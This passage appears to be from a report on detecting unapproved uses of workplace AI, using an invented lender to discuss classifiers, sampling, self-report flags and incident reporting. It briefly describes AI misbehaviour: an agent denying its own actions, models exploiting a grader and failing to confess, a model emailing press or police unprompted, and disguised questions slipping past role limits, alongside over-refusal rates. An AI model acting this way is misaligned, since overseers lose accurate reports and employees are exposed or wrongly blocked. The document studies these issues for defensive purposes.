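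Classifiers do well at separating work from personal use. *When Less Is More* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.815 between a model and the majority of three human labelers on 1,000 workplace queries, though the model also had information about each employee's job. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found 88% accuracy and a kappa of 0.82 for distinguishing work, coursework and personal use. Finer labels are harder to apply, even for people. In *Working with AI* (2025), three authors matched conversations to a US government list of 332 work activities, and kappa between pairs of authors ranged from 0.41 to 0.58.

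These studies offer only rough substitutes for a measure of consequence. Counts and colleagues found that "making decisions and solving problems" was among the most common goals of Microsoft's users, but that category could include choosing a chart for a presentation. OpenAI divides use into asking, doing and expressing. The version in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) defines asking as seeking information or advice to "be better informed or make better decisions". A question about a past football match and a question about who deserves a refund would both count as asking, while the hardship summary would count as doing. Even a classifier that applied these labels perfectly would not identify which conversations affect a customer.

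The hypothetical lender would therefore have to test a consequence classifier itself. Two employees who know the lending business could independently label the same few hundred conversations, using the list of decisions that need approval. If they often disagree, the lender should rewrite the list before attributing errors to the classifier.

The published results on reliance are poor. For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people labeled 100 messages as collaborative or directive (roughly, whether the user works with the assistant or just gives it orders). They agreed moderately with one another, at a kappa of 0.51, but the classifier's agreement with their majority label was only 0.27. *Working with AI* also had a model rate the scope of the AI's contribution on a six-point scale. The model fell further short of human agreement on scope than on work activities.

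Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closest to measuring reliance directly. They used Clio to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations for signs that the user was handing over judgments or value-laden decisions. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Some users did report what they had done, for example by returning to say that they had sent a message the assistant wrote and regretted it. An adviser at the invented lender might write "refused him as you suggested, now draft the letter". When advisers don't say what they did, the lender would need to match the assistant's replies with its records of decisions.

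### Why most flags on a rare use are false

Suppose 0.5% of the invented lender's 200,000 monthly conversations concern hardship applications, which is 1,000 conversations. A classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of them, and 98% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 98% of the others alone:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| About hardship applications | 1,000 | 900 |
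| About anything else | 199,000 | 3,980 |
| All | 200,000 | 4,880 |

Only 900 of the 4,880 flags (18%) are correct. The classifier wrongly flags 2% of conversations that aren't about hardship, but there are 199 of these for every one that is. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of correct flags only to 20%, whereas raising specificity to 99.8% would increase it to 69%.

Finding the conversations that contribute to a decision is even harder. If 300 of the 1,000 do and the rest are permitted work on letters, the classifier would find about 270 of the 300. A reviewer would then read 18 flagged conversations for each one that contributes to a decision. A manager who treated every flag as misconduct would be wrong almost every time. Anthropic does not punish users based on Clio's clusters alone, and an employer has at least as much reason to check before punishing anyone.

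### Estimating how common a use is

Too many false flags make a classifier a weak case-finder, but the same classifier can still measure prevalence, the true share of conversations that concern hardship. If that share is *p*, the flagged share is

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for disease screening:

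p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The classifier flagged 4,880 of the invented lender's 200,000 conversations, or 2.44%. The formula recovers the true rate of 0.5% without anyone having to know which flags are right: (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044/0.88 = 0.005.

The formula needs accurate error rates, especially when the use is rare. If the invented lender assumed a specificity of 98% but the true value were 97.5%, it would estimate a prevalence of 1.07%, about twice the truth. If the true value were 98.5%, the estimate would be slightly below zero, which is obviously wrong.

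To measure a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point, the lender would need about 3,000 hand-labeled conversations that are not about hardship. Published studies have used far fewer. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog critique, OpenAI validated its 2025 classifiers on only 149 conversations, and the human labelers often disagreed. With a sample of 149, the margin of error would be more than two percentage points either way. That margin hardly matters for OpenAI's finding that about 27% of messages were for work, but it is too wide for an estimate of 0.5% to be useful.

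Changes over time are easier to measure. If the flagged share rises from 2.44% to 2.88%, the formula gives a rise in prevalence of 0.44/0.88 = 0.5 percentage points. The assumed specificity affects this result only slightly, as long as the classifier's error rates are the same in both months. The lender should relabel a sample whenever it changes the classifier or staff start using the assistant for a new kind of ordinary work.

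### A commercial product

RecordPoint's *Drift Analysis* is the help page for a product that compares prompts with a stated purpose. When a user starts an analysis, the software compares recent prompts and responses with the system's purpose, approved uses, business goals and past activity. It scores four things:

| Score | Weight | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 25% | Requests outside the intended purpose |
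| Behavior and output | 35% | Responses that depart from the intended role |
| Tools and grounding | 25% | Stale information, failed searches or gaps in ability |
| Configuration and version | 15% | Changed settings or mismatched versions |

The weighted total is a risk score out of 100, which the software converts into a level from low to critical. The software can set a higher minimum level if the behavior or grounding problems are serious. It also records a probable cause and recommended actions, and lets a reviewer dismiss the finding or open an incident.

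Comparing a system with its written purpose is a good idea, and few employers could build the reporting tools cheaply. But 40% of the weight goes to faults that can occur without any repurposing. The weights alone would give a total of only 25 if every request were outside the purpose and the other scores were zero. The comparison with past activity could also make an unapproved use look normal if staff had been doing it from the start.

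RecordPoint's page includes no sensitivity, specificity or comparison with human labels, so a buyer cannot calculate how many findings will be false or adjust the score to estimate prevalence. The hypothetical lender could ask for those figures, or test the product on a few hundred conversations its own staff have labeled. The test should include pairs of prompts on the same topic but with different labels, since a product that only recognizes topics would do well without them.

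### Choosing which conversations people read

However good the classifier, people have to read some conversations to check it. Suppose 10,000 of the invented lender's monthly conversations come from high-stakes teams, such as those that handle hardship requests and refunds, and that these include 800 of the 1,000 about hardship applications. The lender could choose what to read in several ways:

| Design | Conversations read | Hardship conversations found, on average | Main weakness |
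|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200,000 | 1,000 | Takes about 6,700 hours |
| Everything the classifier flags | 4,880 | 900 | Misses uses outside the classifier's categories |
| A random sample | 1,000 | 5 | Finds few cases |
| 500 from high-stakes teams and 500 from all others | 1,000 | About 41 | Depends on choosing the right teams |

The random sample is the easiest to defend, because every conversation is equally likely to be selected, whichever employee had it. It gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of a use that makes up 0.5% of conversations, and it will usually miss a very rare use. If one small team has 20 unapproved conversations a month, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of including none of them.

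Sampling from high-stakes teams finds eight times as many cases for the same work, but the lender must weight the results. Each conversation read from those teams represents 20, and each one from the other teams represents 380. Forty cases from the high-stakes teams and none from the others would give an estimate of 800, and one case from the others would raise it to 1,180. An analyst who ignored the weights and divided 41 cases by 1,000 conversations would get 4.1%, about eight times the true rate. With the weights, the typical error is about 300 conversations, compared with about 450 for the random sample.

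Reviewing conversations only from high-stakes teams would have a worse fault, because reviewers would never discover that another team had started making high-stakes decisions. The hypothetical lender should keep the half of the sample that covers everyone else and run the classifier on all conversations, since that costs little.

### Tasks split across conversations

An adviser at the invented lender could ask for a summary of a customer's letter in one conversation, the hardship policy's rules on illness in another, and a refusal letter in a third. Each request looks like permitted work, but together they cover most of a hardship decision. Some employees might split requests up to avoid detection, but many people simply open a new conversation for each one.

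An obvious approach is to classify related conversations together. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) describes a method where a model summarizes all of a user's conversations, then labels each conversation using that summary as context. This improved the labels substantially, though they described the general area of use rather than decisions. Tamkin and colleagues also found abuse that could not be detected from single conversations, such as a network of automated accounts generating keywords for search engines.

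A summary of everything an employee has asked is far more intrusive than a label on one conversation. The hypothetical lender could instead group conversations by customer. Software would replace each customer number with a code before removing personal details, then send the classifier all the conversations from the same week that share a code. This would also connect requests from two advisers working on the same case. It would fail if staff left out the customer number, so the lender might have to match names or dates as well.

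AI agents create a similar gap, because much of their work happens outside any conversation. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that in June its agent, Codex, generated 64% of the tokens (short pieces of text) that Codex and ChatGPT together produced for enterprise customers. Agents write a lot for each task, so their share of tasks is probably smaller. The lender would still need to classify each agent's instructions and actions along with the chats.

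### Personal accounts

An employee can also paste a hardship application into a personal account that the invented lender can't see. Chatterji and colleagues covered only workspaces that organizations administer, so OpenAI's figures for enterprise use exclude personal accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from individual accounts through September 2026, including those about work, but an employer can't use it to tell which messages its staff sent.

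The lender can count visits from its computers to outside assistants without reading what staff type. It can also block uploads of customer files, although an employee could still photograph the screen. Providing a good approved assistant would probably help more than blocking, because staff who can draft a letter quickly at work have less reason to do it elsewhere. If visits to outside assistants rise just after the lender starts classifying conversations, a fall in flagged hardship conversations may mean only that staff are having them with outside assistants instead.

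### Employee-monitoring law

Reading staff's conversations with an assistant monitors them, and some of those conversations are private. Counts and colleagues estimate that about 10% of use of Microsoft's workplace chat is personal. At that rate, the hypothetical lender would hold 20,000 personal conversations a month, some perhaps about an employee's own health or debts.

European law allows such monitoring within limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer whose employer had read his messages on a work chat account and dismissed him for personal use. The court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life because they had not properly examined whether he knew about the monitoring in advance, how far it intruded, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. German law gives works councils,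 which represent employees, a say over technical systems that can monitor behavior at work. In the United States the rules are generally looser, though New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

The invented lender can address much of this concern in how it designs the pipeline. The lender should tell staff what it classifies and why, delete conversations labeled as personal before anyone reads them, and report totals without names. Even the best classifiers get some of those labels wrong, so a reviewer who opens a private conversation by mistake should close it and record the error. As with the scoring logs, a reviewer should need a second person's approval to identify an employee.

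The lender should ask staff what they use the assistant for, which a works council might reasonably prefer to classifying their requests, but employees who don't realize that a summary can determine a decision won't report it. The assistant could also raise the issue while the employee is still typing, which would not require a reviewer.

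## Having the model report a mismatch itself

In a self-report, the model flags a request that seems to fall outside its approved use. The flag can arrive before anyone has acted on the answer, whereas classifying logged conversations finds such requests days or weeks later. However, the model can only flag a mismatch that is evident from its inputs.

The model behind the invented lender's support score can't report a mismatch, because it receives only a row of numbers, such as a borrower's income and missed payments. It produces the same score whether the support team or the card team will use it. A program placed between the callers and the model would have to report the mismatch instead. It could compare the caller, the declared purpose and the borrower's original lender with the approved-use record, and withhold the score if they conflict. The program doesn't run if the card team reads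 the scores from a copied table.

A language model has more information about how it is being used. The lender's general-purpose assistant receives a system prompt (the standing instructions an organization gives a language model before users write to it), the employee's request, any attached files, and a list of tools it can use. If the system prompt states the approved use, the model can compare the request with it. A spreadsheet of hardship applications with an empty column headed "approve?" makes it almost certain that the employee is deciding those applications. If the assistant is about to use a tool to change a customer's credit limit, the conversation is clearly contributing to a decision.

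The model gets no information about what happens to its reply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that a model running inside another company's software can't know how its messages relate to what a user does or sees. However capable the model is, it can't tell whether an adviser will only file its summary or use it to make a decision, although it could ask.

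### Four ways to respond

The assistant can refuse a request that clearly matches a forbidden decision, preferably giving the employee a reason and the name of someone who can approve the use. Refusing prevents the use in that conversation, but a mistaken refusal blocks legitimate work, and an employee may reword the request or take it to a personal account. Refusals are also hard to count. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, found that 72% of 144 bare refusals from the older model GPT-4o were identical. It describes newer models as giving more varied refusals with reasons. Employees will probably prefer these, but an analyst can't find them by searching for one sentence.

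When a request could be either permitted or forbidden, the assistant can ask what the output is for. At the invented lender, "Have you already decided this application?" is a good question because the answer usually determines whether the lender's rules permit the request. Asking it in all of the lender's conversations about hardship, about 1,000 a month, would interrupt only 0.5% of all conversations. The question would also alert an honest adviser who hadn't thought of a summary as part of a decision. But it becomes useless once staff learn which answer gets their request permitted. OpenAI's 2025 document includes a similar warning that users who must confirm an AI agent's trivial actions may start confirming everything automatically.

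The assistant can also respond to the same mismatch by attaching a structured flag, a short record with fixed fields, to the log entry. It may still answer, so a false alarm barely affects the employee and the lender can have the assistant flag doubtful cases. The employee might see one line saying that the assistant has recorded a flag, or nothing if the lender hides it. The weakness is that a customer may already have lost a payment holiday by the time somebody reads the flag, and perhaps nobody will read it.

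Finally, the assistant can send a notice to a named owner inside the organization. This is suitable when an employee clearly asks for a consequential decision, or when a team has collected several flags in a week. The employee sees who received the notice and why. If the assistant mistakenly sent a notice for 1% of the lender's 200,000 monthly conversations, the owner would receive 2,000 a month, or about 100 every working day, and would soon stop opening them. Notices also fail when the owner is the person making the request, so the lender needs a second recipient in another department.

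The lender can combine these responses. The assistant could ask about the request when it is unsure, then refuse and flag it if the answer makes clear that it falls outside the approved use. A separate program could count the flags and determine when to notify the owner.

### An instruction and a flag for the lender's assistant

Suppose a manager at the invented lender uploads 14 hardship applications and asks the assistant to rank them by who most deserves help, because the budget covers only five. The lender's system prompt could include this:

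> Staff may use you to draft, edit and summarize text. The lender has not approved you to help decide lending, credit limits, refunds, hardship requests, hiring or discipline. Helping to decide includes recommending an outcome, ranking people, and summarizing evidence for an open case. You may draft a letter about a decision that staff have already made. If you cannot tell whether a case is open, ask once. If it is open, do not recommend, rank or summarize. Say which rule applies, say that you are recording a flag, and offer any help the rules allow. Then use the flag tool. Describe the request, not the person's motives, and leave out customers' details. Do not send the flag anywhere else.

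The manager would read that the assistant can't rank the applications because the lender hasn't approved it for hardship decisions, that it has recorded the request, and that it can draft the letters once the manager has decided. The flag could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time and conversation | 3 December 2026, 10:42; conversation 55107 | Logging program |
| Approved-use record | Assistant, version 4 | Logging program |
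| Decision affected | Hardship requests | Model |
| Request | Rank 14 applications | Model |
| Stated purpose | Choosing five applicants to help | Model, from the user's words |
| Certainty | Clear | Model |
| Response | Declined to rank; offered to draft letters | Model |

The logging program supplies the facts it can record directly, because the model could get them wrong. An investigator can check the model's entries against the saved conversation. The certainty field allows only "clear" or "unclear", since a figure such as 87% would suggest a precision that nobody has tested. The flag doesn't name the manager, and an investigator would need a second person's approval to look up the name, as with the lender's other logs.

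### Whether models keep to an assigned role

An instruction like this is useful only if the model follows it. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models stay within an assigned role. They wrote 21 system prompts, including ones for a bank assistant and a human resources assistant. Each prompt set out the role, what the model should and shouldn't do, and a reply for out-of-scope questions.

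For each role they prepared 50 questions that the model should answer. They also used 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from a standard test collection, which every role should refuse. Another model then rewrote these to look as if they belonged to the role, while keeping the underlying question. A chemistry question might arrive wrapped in a bank customer's inquiry. The English results varied widely:

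| Model | Questions within the role that it accepted | Plain off-role questions that it refused | Disguised off-role questions that it refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

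Lei and colleagues combine the columns into a score, 2*AR*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is the acceptance rate and *R* is the average of the two refusal rates. GPT-5 has an *R* of about 81% and scores about 89 out of 100. A buyer should look at the columns separately, because a model can score well and still refuse too many legitimate questions. Mistral's score of about 80 was among the highest for models with publicly available weights, but it refused 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer, which is too many for regular office use.

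If the rates in the table held for the invented lender's 200,000 conversations a month, GPT-5 would wrongly refuse about 1,900 of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 10,500.

A short reminder sometimes helped a great deal. Adding a sentence after each question that told the model to focus on its system prompt raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of questions within its role. But the same reminder lowered the acceptance rate for legitimate questions from 97% to 57% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model. Letting a model reason before answering also had mixed effects. Among versions of Qwen-3, reasoning lowered the 32B model's refusal rate for disguised questions from 17% to 4% but raised the 30B model's from 24% to 93%.

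One mistake could also lead to others in the same conversation. After Llama-3.3 had answered one disguised question while acting as the human resources helper, its refusal rate fell from almost 100% to 53% for plain off-role questions and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones. The invented lender could guard against this by having a separate copy of the model, which isn't given the assistant's earlier replies, compare each request with the approved use.

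An organization can also train the model instead of relying on a prompt. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained three families of models to answer only certain kinds of request. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best when the examples of irrelevant requests were diverse, and Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the model's internal processing of unwanted requests, did quite well when they were not. Few lenders will train their own assistant, but the diversity of examples also matters in a system prompt. Ten requests to rank hardship applicants probably teach a model less than a mixture of rankings, summaries and disguised questions about refunds.

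These results apply only partly to a change of purpose. In both studies, the request contains the material that should trigger a refusal. For example, a chemistry question is still recognizable when it comes with a bank customer's story. At the lender, permitted and forbidden requests can share a topic, and the text may not contain the evidence that separates them. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often an assistant would notice a new use.

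The disguised questions show a problem the lender could also face. A manager could innocently write, "Put these applications in a table for tomorrow's meeting, most urgent first," which reads like a formatting request but asks for a ranking. If polite wording can get a chemistry question past a bank assistant, it can probably get a hardship ranking past the lender's assistant. All the models in the table are at least a year old, and newer ones may well do better, so the lender should test the model it uses.

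### Training models to admit departures

An organization can ask the model after it answers whether its answer followed the rules, instead of asking it to stop a bad request. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report on its own answers. After the model answers, it receives a further instruction to report which instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

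During training, a separate model scores the report only for honesty and completeness. That score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a violation. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so, and keep whatever it gained from misbehaving.

In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure is encouraging but easy to misread, because OpenAI defines it as a share of all the tests, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had broken its instructions in a fifth of the tests, 4.4% would mean it failed to confess 22% of its violations.

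OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. This supports rewarding answers and confessions separately, though OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data.

For the invented lender, a confession would be most useful when the assistant breaks its own instruction. If it ranked the 14 applications, a confession that listed "do not rank people in open cases" as a broken instruction would be a good flag. Its section on uncertainties could also help by recording that the assistant couldn't tell whether a summary would settle a case.

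But almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. This makes confessions less promising for detecting repurposing, where the usual difficulty is confusion about the purpose. A model can truthfully report that it summarized an application accurately and followed every rule it knew to be relevant, while an adviser uses the summary to refuse help. Training the model to be honest wouldn't reveal this use, because the model has no information about it.

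Related work has the same limit. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) trained models to admit factual errors, then questioned them about hidden objectives. The trained models' admissions had an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the untrained model, which lied. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. So training a model to admit one kind of failing can carry over to another. But these models had been given the hidden objectives, whereas the lender's assistant may have no information about the manager's plans.

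The method can also make a model less accurate. It trains the model on conversations in which the model gives a false answer half the time and then says whether it lied. Chaurasia, Tan and Li report in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that the trained model makes more factual mistakes on questions similar to those in its training. An assistant that makes more errors would be a poor choice for an office that mostly writes letters, even if it also admits more of them.

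### Misstated purposes and false accounts

The manager with 14 applications could say they are for a training exercise. A trainer who had invented 14 applicants might write the same thing. The assistant has no good way to tell these cases apart. Refusing both would annoy the trainer without stopping a determined manager, so it is more useful to record the stated purpose. If five of the 14 turn out to be real customers who received help the next day in the ranked order, the lender has evidence that the explanation was false.

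Models may also be too ready to believe such explanations. In its 2025 document, OpenAI tells them to assume positive intent when they interpret ambiguous requests. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) gave four Claude models a written scenario about a whistleblower. The models rated the whistleblower 0.59 to 1.59 points more prosocial than human respondents did. This is only weak evidence that a model may err on the charitable side, because judging a character's motives isn't the same as detecting a cover story.

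Reading requests charitably has advantages, since most people who mention hardship to the lender's assistant want help with a letter, and an assistant that often raised suspicions would be tiresome to use. Most of its flags would probably be false, like the classifier's, so a flag should lead to a conversation with the employee rather than a disciplinary case.

An uploaded file can also mislead the assistant if it contains a line saying that the compliance department has approved this use, whether somebody added the line deliberately or copied it from an old template. OpenAI's 2025 document says that text in attachments should carry no authority unless a proper instruction gives it some. The lender can make false claims of approval easier to disregard by keeping real approvals in the system prompt, where staff can't edit them.

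A model's account of its own conduct can also be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had denied something it had done. The lender should check the "Response" field of a flag against the saved reply, and shouldn't treat the absence of flags as evidence that nobody is misusing the assistant.

Checking a reassuring report is harder than checking an admission. If the assistant admits that it broke the rules by ranking applicants, a reviewer can open the conversation and see the ranking, but checking a report that everything was fine means looking for every possible problem. A critic in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects to confession training on these grounds, arguing that a false "this is fine" may be as hard to verify as the original answer. The critic accepts that honesty is probably easier for models today, but doubts that this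 will last as they get better at predicting which false statements people will catch. The lender can reduce the problem by reading a small random sample of unflagged conversations.

### Whether a model should report on its user

A flag recording that a manager asked for a hardship ranking is a report about the manager, even if the lender words it politely. People disagree about whether AI models should make such reports. Anthropic drew attention to the question in May 2025, when it published tests of Claude Opus 4. The model sometimes emailed the press or law enforcement in scenarios that involved serious wrongdoing, when it had command-line access and a prompt to take initiative.

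The model can report a new use early because it is present when that use begins. A human reviewer might not see the manager's request until weeks after the lender has turned nine families away. A count of flags would also have helped the US Department of Veterans Affairs, once it had stated which clinical uses it approved. However, the Copilot search at West Midlands Police would probably have looked too ordinary for the model to flag.

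If staff think the assistant reports on them, they will trust it less and may stop asking the awkward questions they most need help with, including whether a planned use is allowed. Privacy is just as serious a concern, because employees confide in these tools. If an adviser mentions a bankruptcy while asking about the hardship policy, that detail shouldn't end up in a manager's inbox. A model that sees only one conversation can also easily misunderstand it, and an innocent employee may then have to answer an accusation when the model can't properly explain what it noticed.

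The strength of these objections depends largely on whom the model tells. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) distinguishes an assistant that tells its own user what it has noticed from one that discloses misconduct outside the conversation. Telling the manager that a ranking is outside the approved use exposes nobody. Telling the police would be extreme, and in most cases absurd, since using the wrong tool for a decision is rarely a crime. Notifying someone else at the lender falls between the two, and whether it is acceptable depends heavily on whether staff knew it could happen.

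### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should generally help with a request that the operator's instructions neither cover nor exclude, using judgment about what the operator would want. An operator is a business that builds on Anthropic's models. This default is sensible when a customer asks a software company's assistant a general coding question, but awkward for the invented lender. If the lender's system prompt said only "help staff with their writing," Claude would have to infer whether the lender would want it to rank some applications, and it might reasonably infer that the lender would.

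In an example from OpenAI's 2025 document, a recipe app's user asks for sports news. The model should steer the user back to cooking, because the question violates the spirit of the developer's instructions. This is closer to what the lender wants, but a hardship ranking would be harder to recognize as off topic than sports news, because it is related to lending.

OpenAI's October 2026 revisions to its Model Spec put more weight on judgment. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new and old editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the order of authority, in which a developer's instructions outrank a user's, is fundamentally unchanged. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers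 and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An organization that wants its assistant to notice a change of purpose would benefit from writing its own hard examples.

Both companies prefer the model to raise concerns inside the conversation. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude object, suggest alternatives, ask for further authorization or decline to take part. Claude may also report a given kind of concern through a designated channel if someone with the authority has explicitly permitted it. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing, because it doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough and a mistake could do serious harm.

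The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, such as by whistleblowing. OpenAI itself monitors for violations of its policies and, after human review, may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to law enforcement. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 edition adds a section telling the model to support human oversight and to flag evidence that its own values have gone wrong or that oversight has been compromised. This duty to be open concerns the model and its oversight, and it doesn't obviously extend to reporting a manager who wants a ranking.

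Neither company's position prevents the lender from using flags. An assistant that records a mismatch because its system prompt says to is following instructions and using a channel the lender set up, which is very different from deciding by itself to email a regulator. But these documents state aims that the models may not yet meet. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the new edition.

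The sensible middle position is for the lender to keep the assistant's flags in a log that stays inside the organization, and to explain the system to staff before switching it on. The assistant would tell the employee each time it flagged something. The employee could see the entry and add a correction, such as "these applicants were invented for a course." Apart from the employee, only the assistant's owner and a named reviewer could read the flags.

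If the lender discloses the flags, managers can word requests to avoid them, so the lender would miss some cases that a secret system would have caught. But it would probably gain more from staff who read the notice, realize that their summaries count as part of a decision, and ask for approval. Employees who discovered a secret system would also have good reason to take their questions to a personal account, where the lender's instruction doesn't apply.

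## Finding new uses through incident reports, surveys and audits

An assistant can flag a request only if somebody types one. The hypothetical lender's debt collectors never do, because they work from a copied spreadsheet, but any of them could easily explain where their list of cases comes from. To learn about such uses, the lender has to ask people or make it easy for them to come forward. Medicine has long dealt with the same problem, because doctors often use approved products for purposes that no regulator has reviewed.

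### How medicine looks for off-label use

Off-label use means using a medicine or medical device for a purpose outside its authorization. Doctors can usually do this legally, and it can be good care, for example when the only drug likely to help a sick child has been tested only on adults. Regulators therefore have reason to find out about off-label use even where they don't forbid it.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation assigns much of this work to manufacturers. As part of post-market surveillance, they must gather data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. Annex XIV also requires a clinical follow-up plan that aims, among other things, to identify "possible systematic misuse or off-label use" and so verify that the intended purpose is correct. Manufacturers can do this by collecting feedback from users, reading the scientific literature and studying patient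 registers.

According to Team-NB (2022), an association of the bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, systematic off-label use that a manufacturer identifies and reports through follow-up may count as clinical data. Requiring the use to be systematic is sensible, because one surgeon's improvisation is weak evidence about whether the stated purpose is right. If half the hospitals that buy a device use it for something else, the manufacturer should reconsider the stated purpose. It has to consider unfavorable data along with favorable data, so it could either seek approval for the new use or warn against it.

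In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a device according to its intended use, which depends on the objective intent of the firm responsible for its labeling. The FDA can infer that intent from the label, advertising, statements by sales staff and the device's design. Under FDA rules since 2021, a firm's knowledge that doctors use an approved device in an unapproved way isn't enough to show that the firm intends that use. This is fair to manufacturers, but it makes intended use a poor guide to how hospitals actually use devices. Intent was a poor guide at the invented lender too, because the support team never intended an improper use of the score.

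To measure off-label use, researchers need to know why each drug was prescribed. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, used a 2001 survey in which a national sample of US doctors recorded each drug and the diagnosis it was for. They compared these pairs with the FDA's approved uses for 160 commonly prescribed drugs. About 21% of use was off-label, and 73% of that had little or no scientific support.

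The hypothetical lender could copy this design, using its approved-use record in place of the FDA's approved uses and the resulting decision in place of the diagnosis. It should sample decisions rather than requests for scores, because the debt collectors make no requests. It should also separate new uses with some evidence behind them from those with none, as Radley and colleagues did, since the first group may only need validation and a signature.

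### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators also collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. They often don't know how many people took a drug, so they can't turn the number of reports into a rate. Instead, they can check whether a particular problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares this share with the same problem's share of reports about other drugs:

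PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that name the drug and the problem, and *b* is the number that name the drug and any other problem. *c* and *d* are the corresponding numbers for all other drugs.

The hypothetical lender can use the same formula, with systems in place of drugs. Suppose 200 of its incident reports mention the support score, and 12 of these concern credit limits. Another 3,000 reports mention other systems, and 30 of those concern credit limits. The shares are 12/200 = 6% and 30/3,000 = 1%, so the ratio is 6. The lender approved the score only for choosing support calls, so credit limits should hardly ever come up in reports about it.

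Evans, Waller and Davis, who described the method for drug safety in 2001, suggested investigating when there are at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The lender has 12 reports, a ratio of 6 and a chi-squared statistic of about 32 (after the standard correction for small numbers), all well above these thresholds.

The ratio still doesn't show that anybody used the score to cut a limit. When an adviser calls a struggling borrower, the borrower may complain that the lender has just cut their credit limit. The adviser then writes an incident report and names the score, because the score prompted the call. A dozen calls like that would produce the same ratio. The next step is to read the 12 reports and run the decision check on the customers they mention.

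Most incidents never produce a report. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found that the median rate of under-reporting for adverse drug reactions was 94%. If people failed to report every kind of incident equally often, the ratio would stay about the same, because both shares would keep their proportions. In practice, some incidents are much more likely to be reported than others:

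| What happens at the invented lender | Share for the score | Share for other systems | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff file the reports described above | 12/200 = 6% | 30/3,000 = 1% | 6 |
| The card team keeps quiet, so 10 of the 12 reports never arrive | 2/190 = 1.1% | 30/3,000 = 1% | 1.1 |
| Wrong telephone numbers prompt 400 more reports about the score | 12/600 = 2% | 30/3,000 = 1% | 2 |
| A fault in the card software prompts 270 more reports about credit limits | 12/200 = 6% | 300/3,270 = 9.2% | 0.7 |
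| Staff correctly name the score in 20 reports that had blamed other systems | 32/220 = 14.5% | 10/2,980 = 0.3% | 43 |

The card team's use of the score is the same in every row, so a low ratio is poor evidence that nobody has repurposed a system, especially when the people who would have to report the use benefit from it. A memo asking staff to watch for misuse of the score would raise the ratio for a while, again without any change in use.

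A clerk could read all 200 reports about the score in a couple of days. The ratio is more useful to an organization with hundreds of systems, where staff can use it to help decide which reports to read first.

### Adding AI to incident reports

None of this works if staff leave AI out of their reports, which may be why the VA's inspectors found no mention of it in the department's safety-reporting system. The invented lender could ask on its incident form, "Did a score, ranking, summary or draft from software contribute?" The form would offer yes, no and don't know as answers, with a space for the system's name. The question leaves out the term "AI" because a card-team employee may think of the score as just a column in a table.

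Employees will often have to answer "don't know." For example, an employee who handles a complaint about a declined card can see that the limit fell, but not why. The person who processes the reports could then look up the decision in the lender's logs and fill in the answer. This is another reason to store the score's identifier with each new limit.

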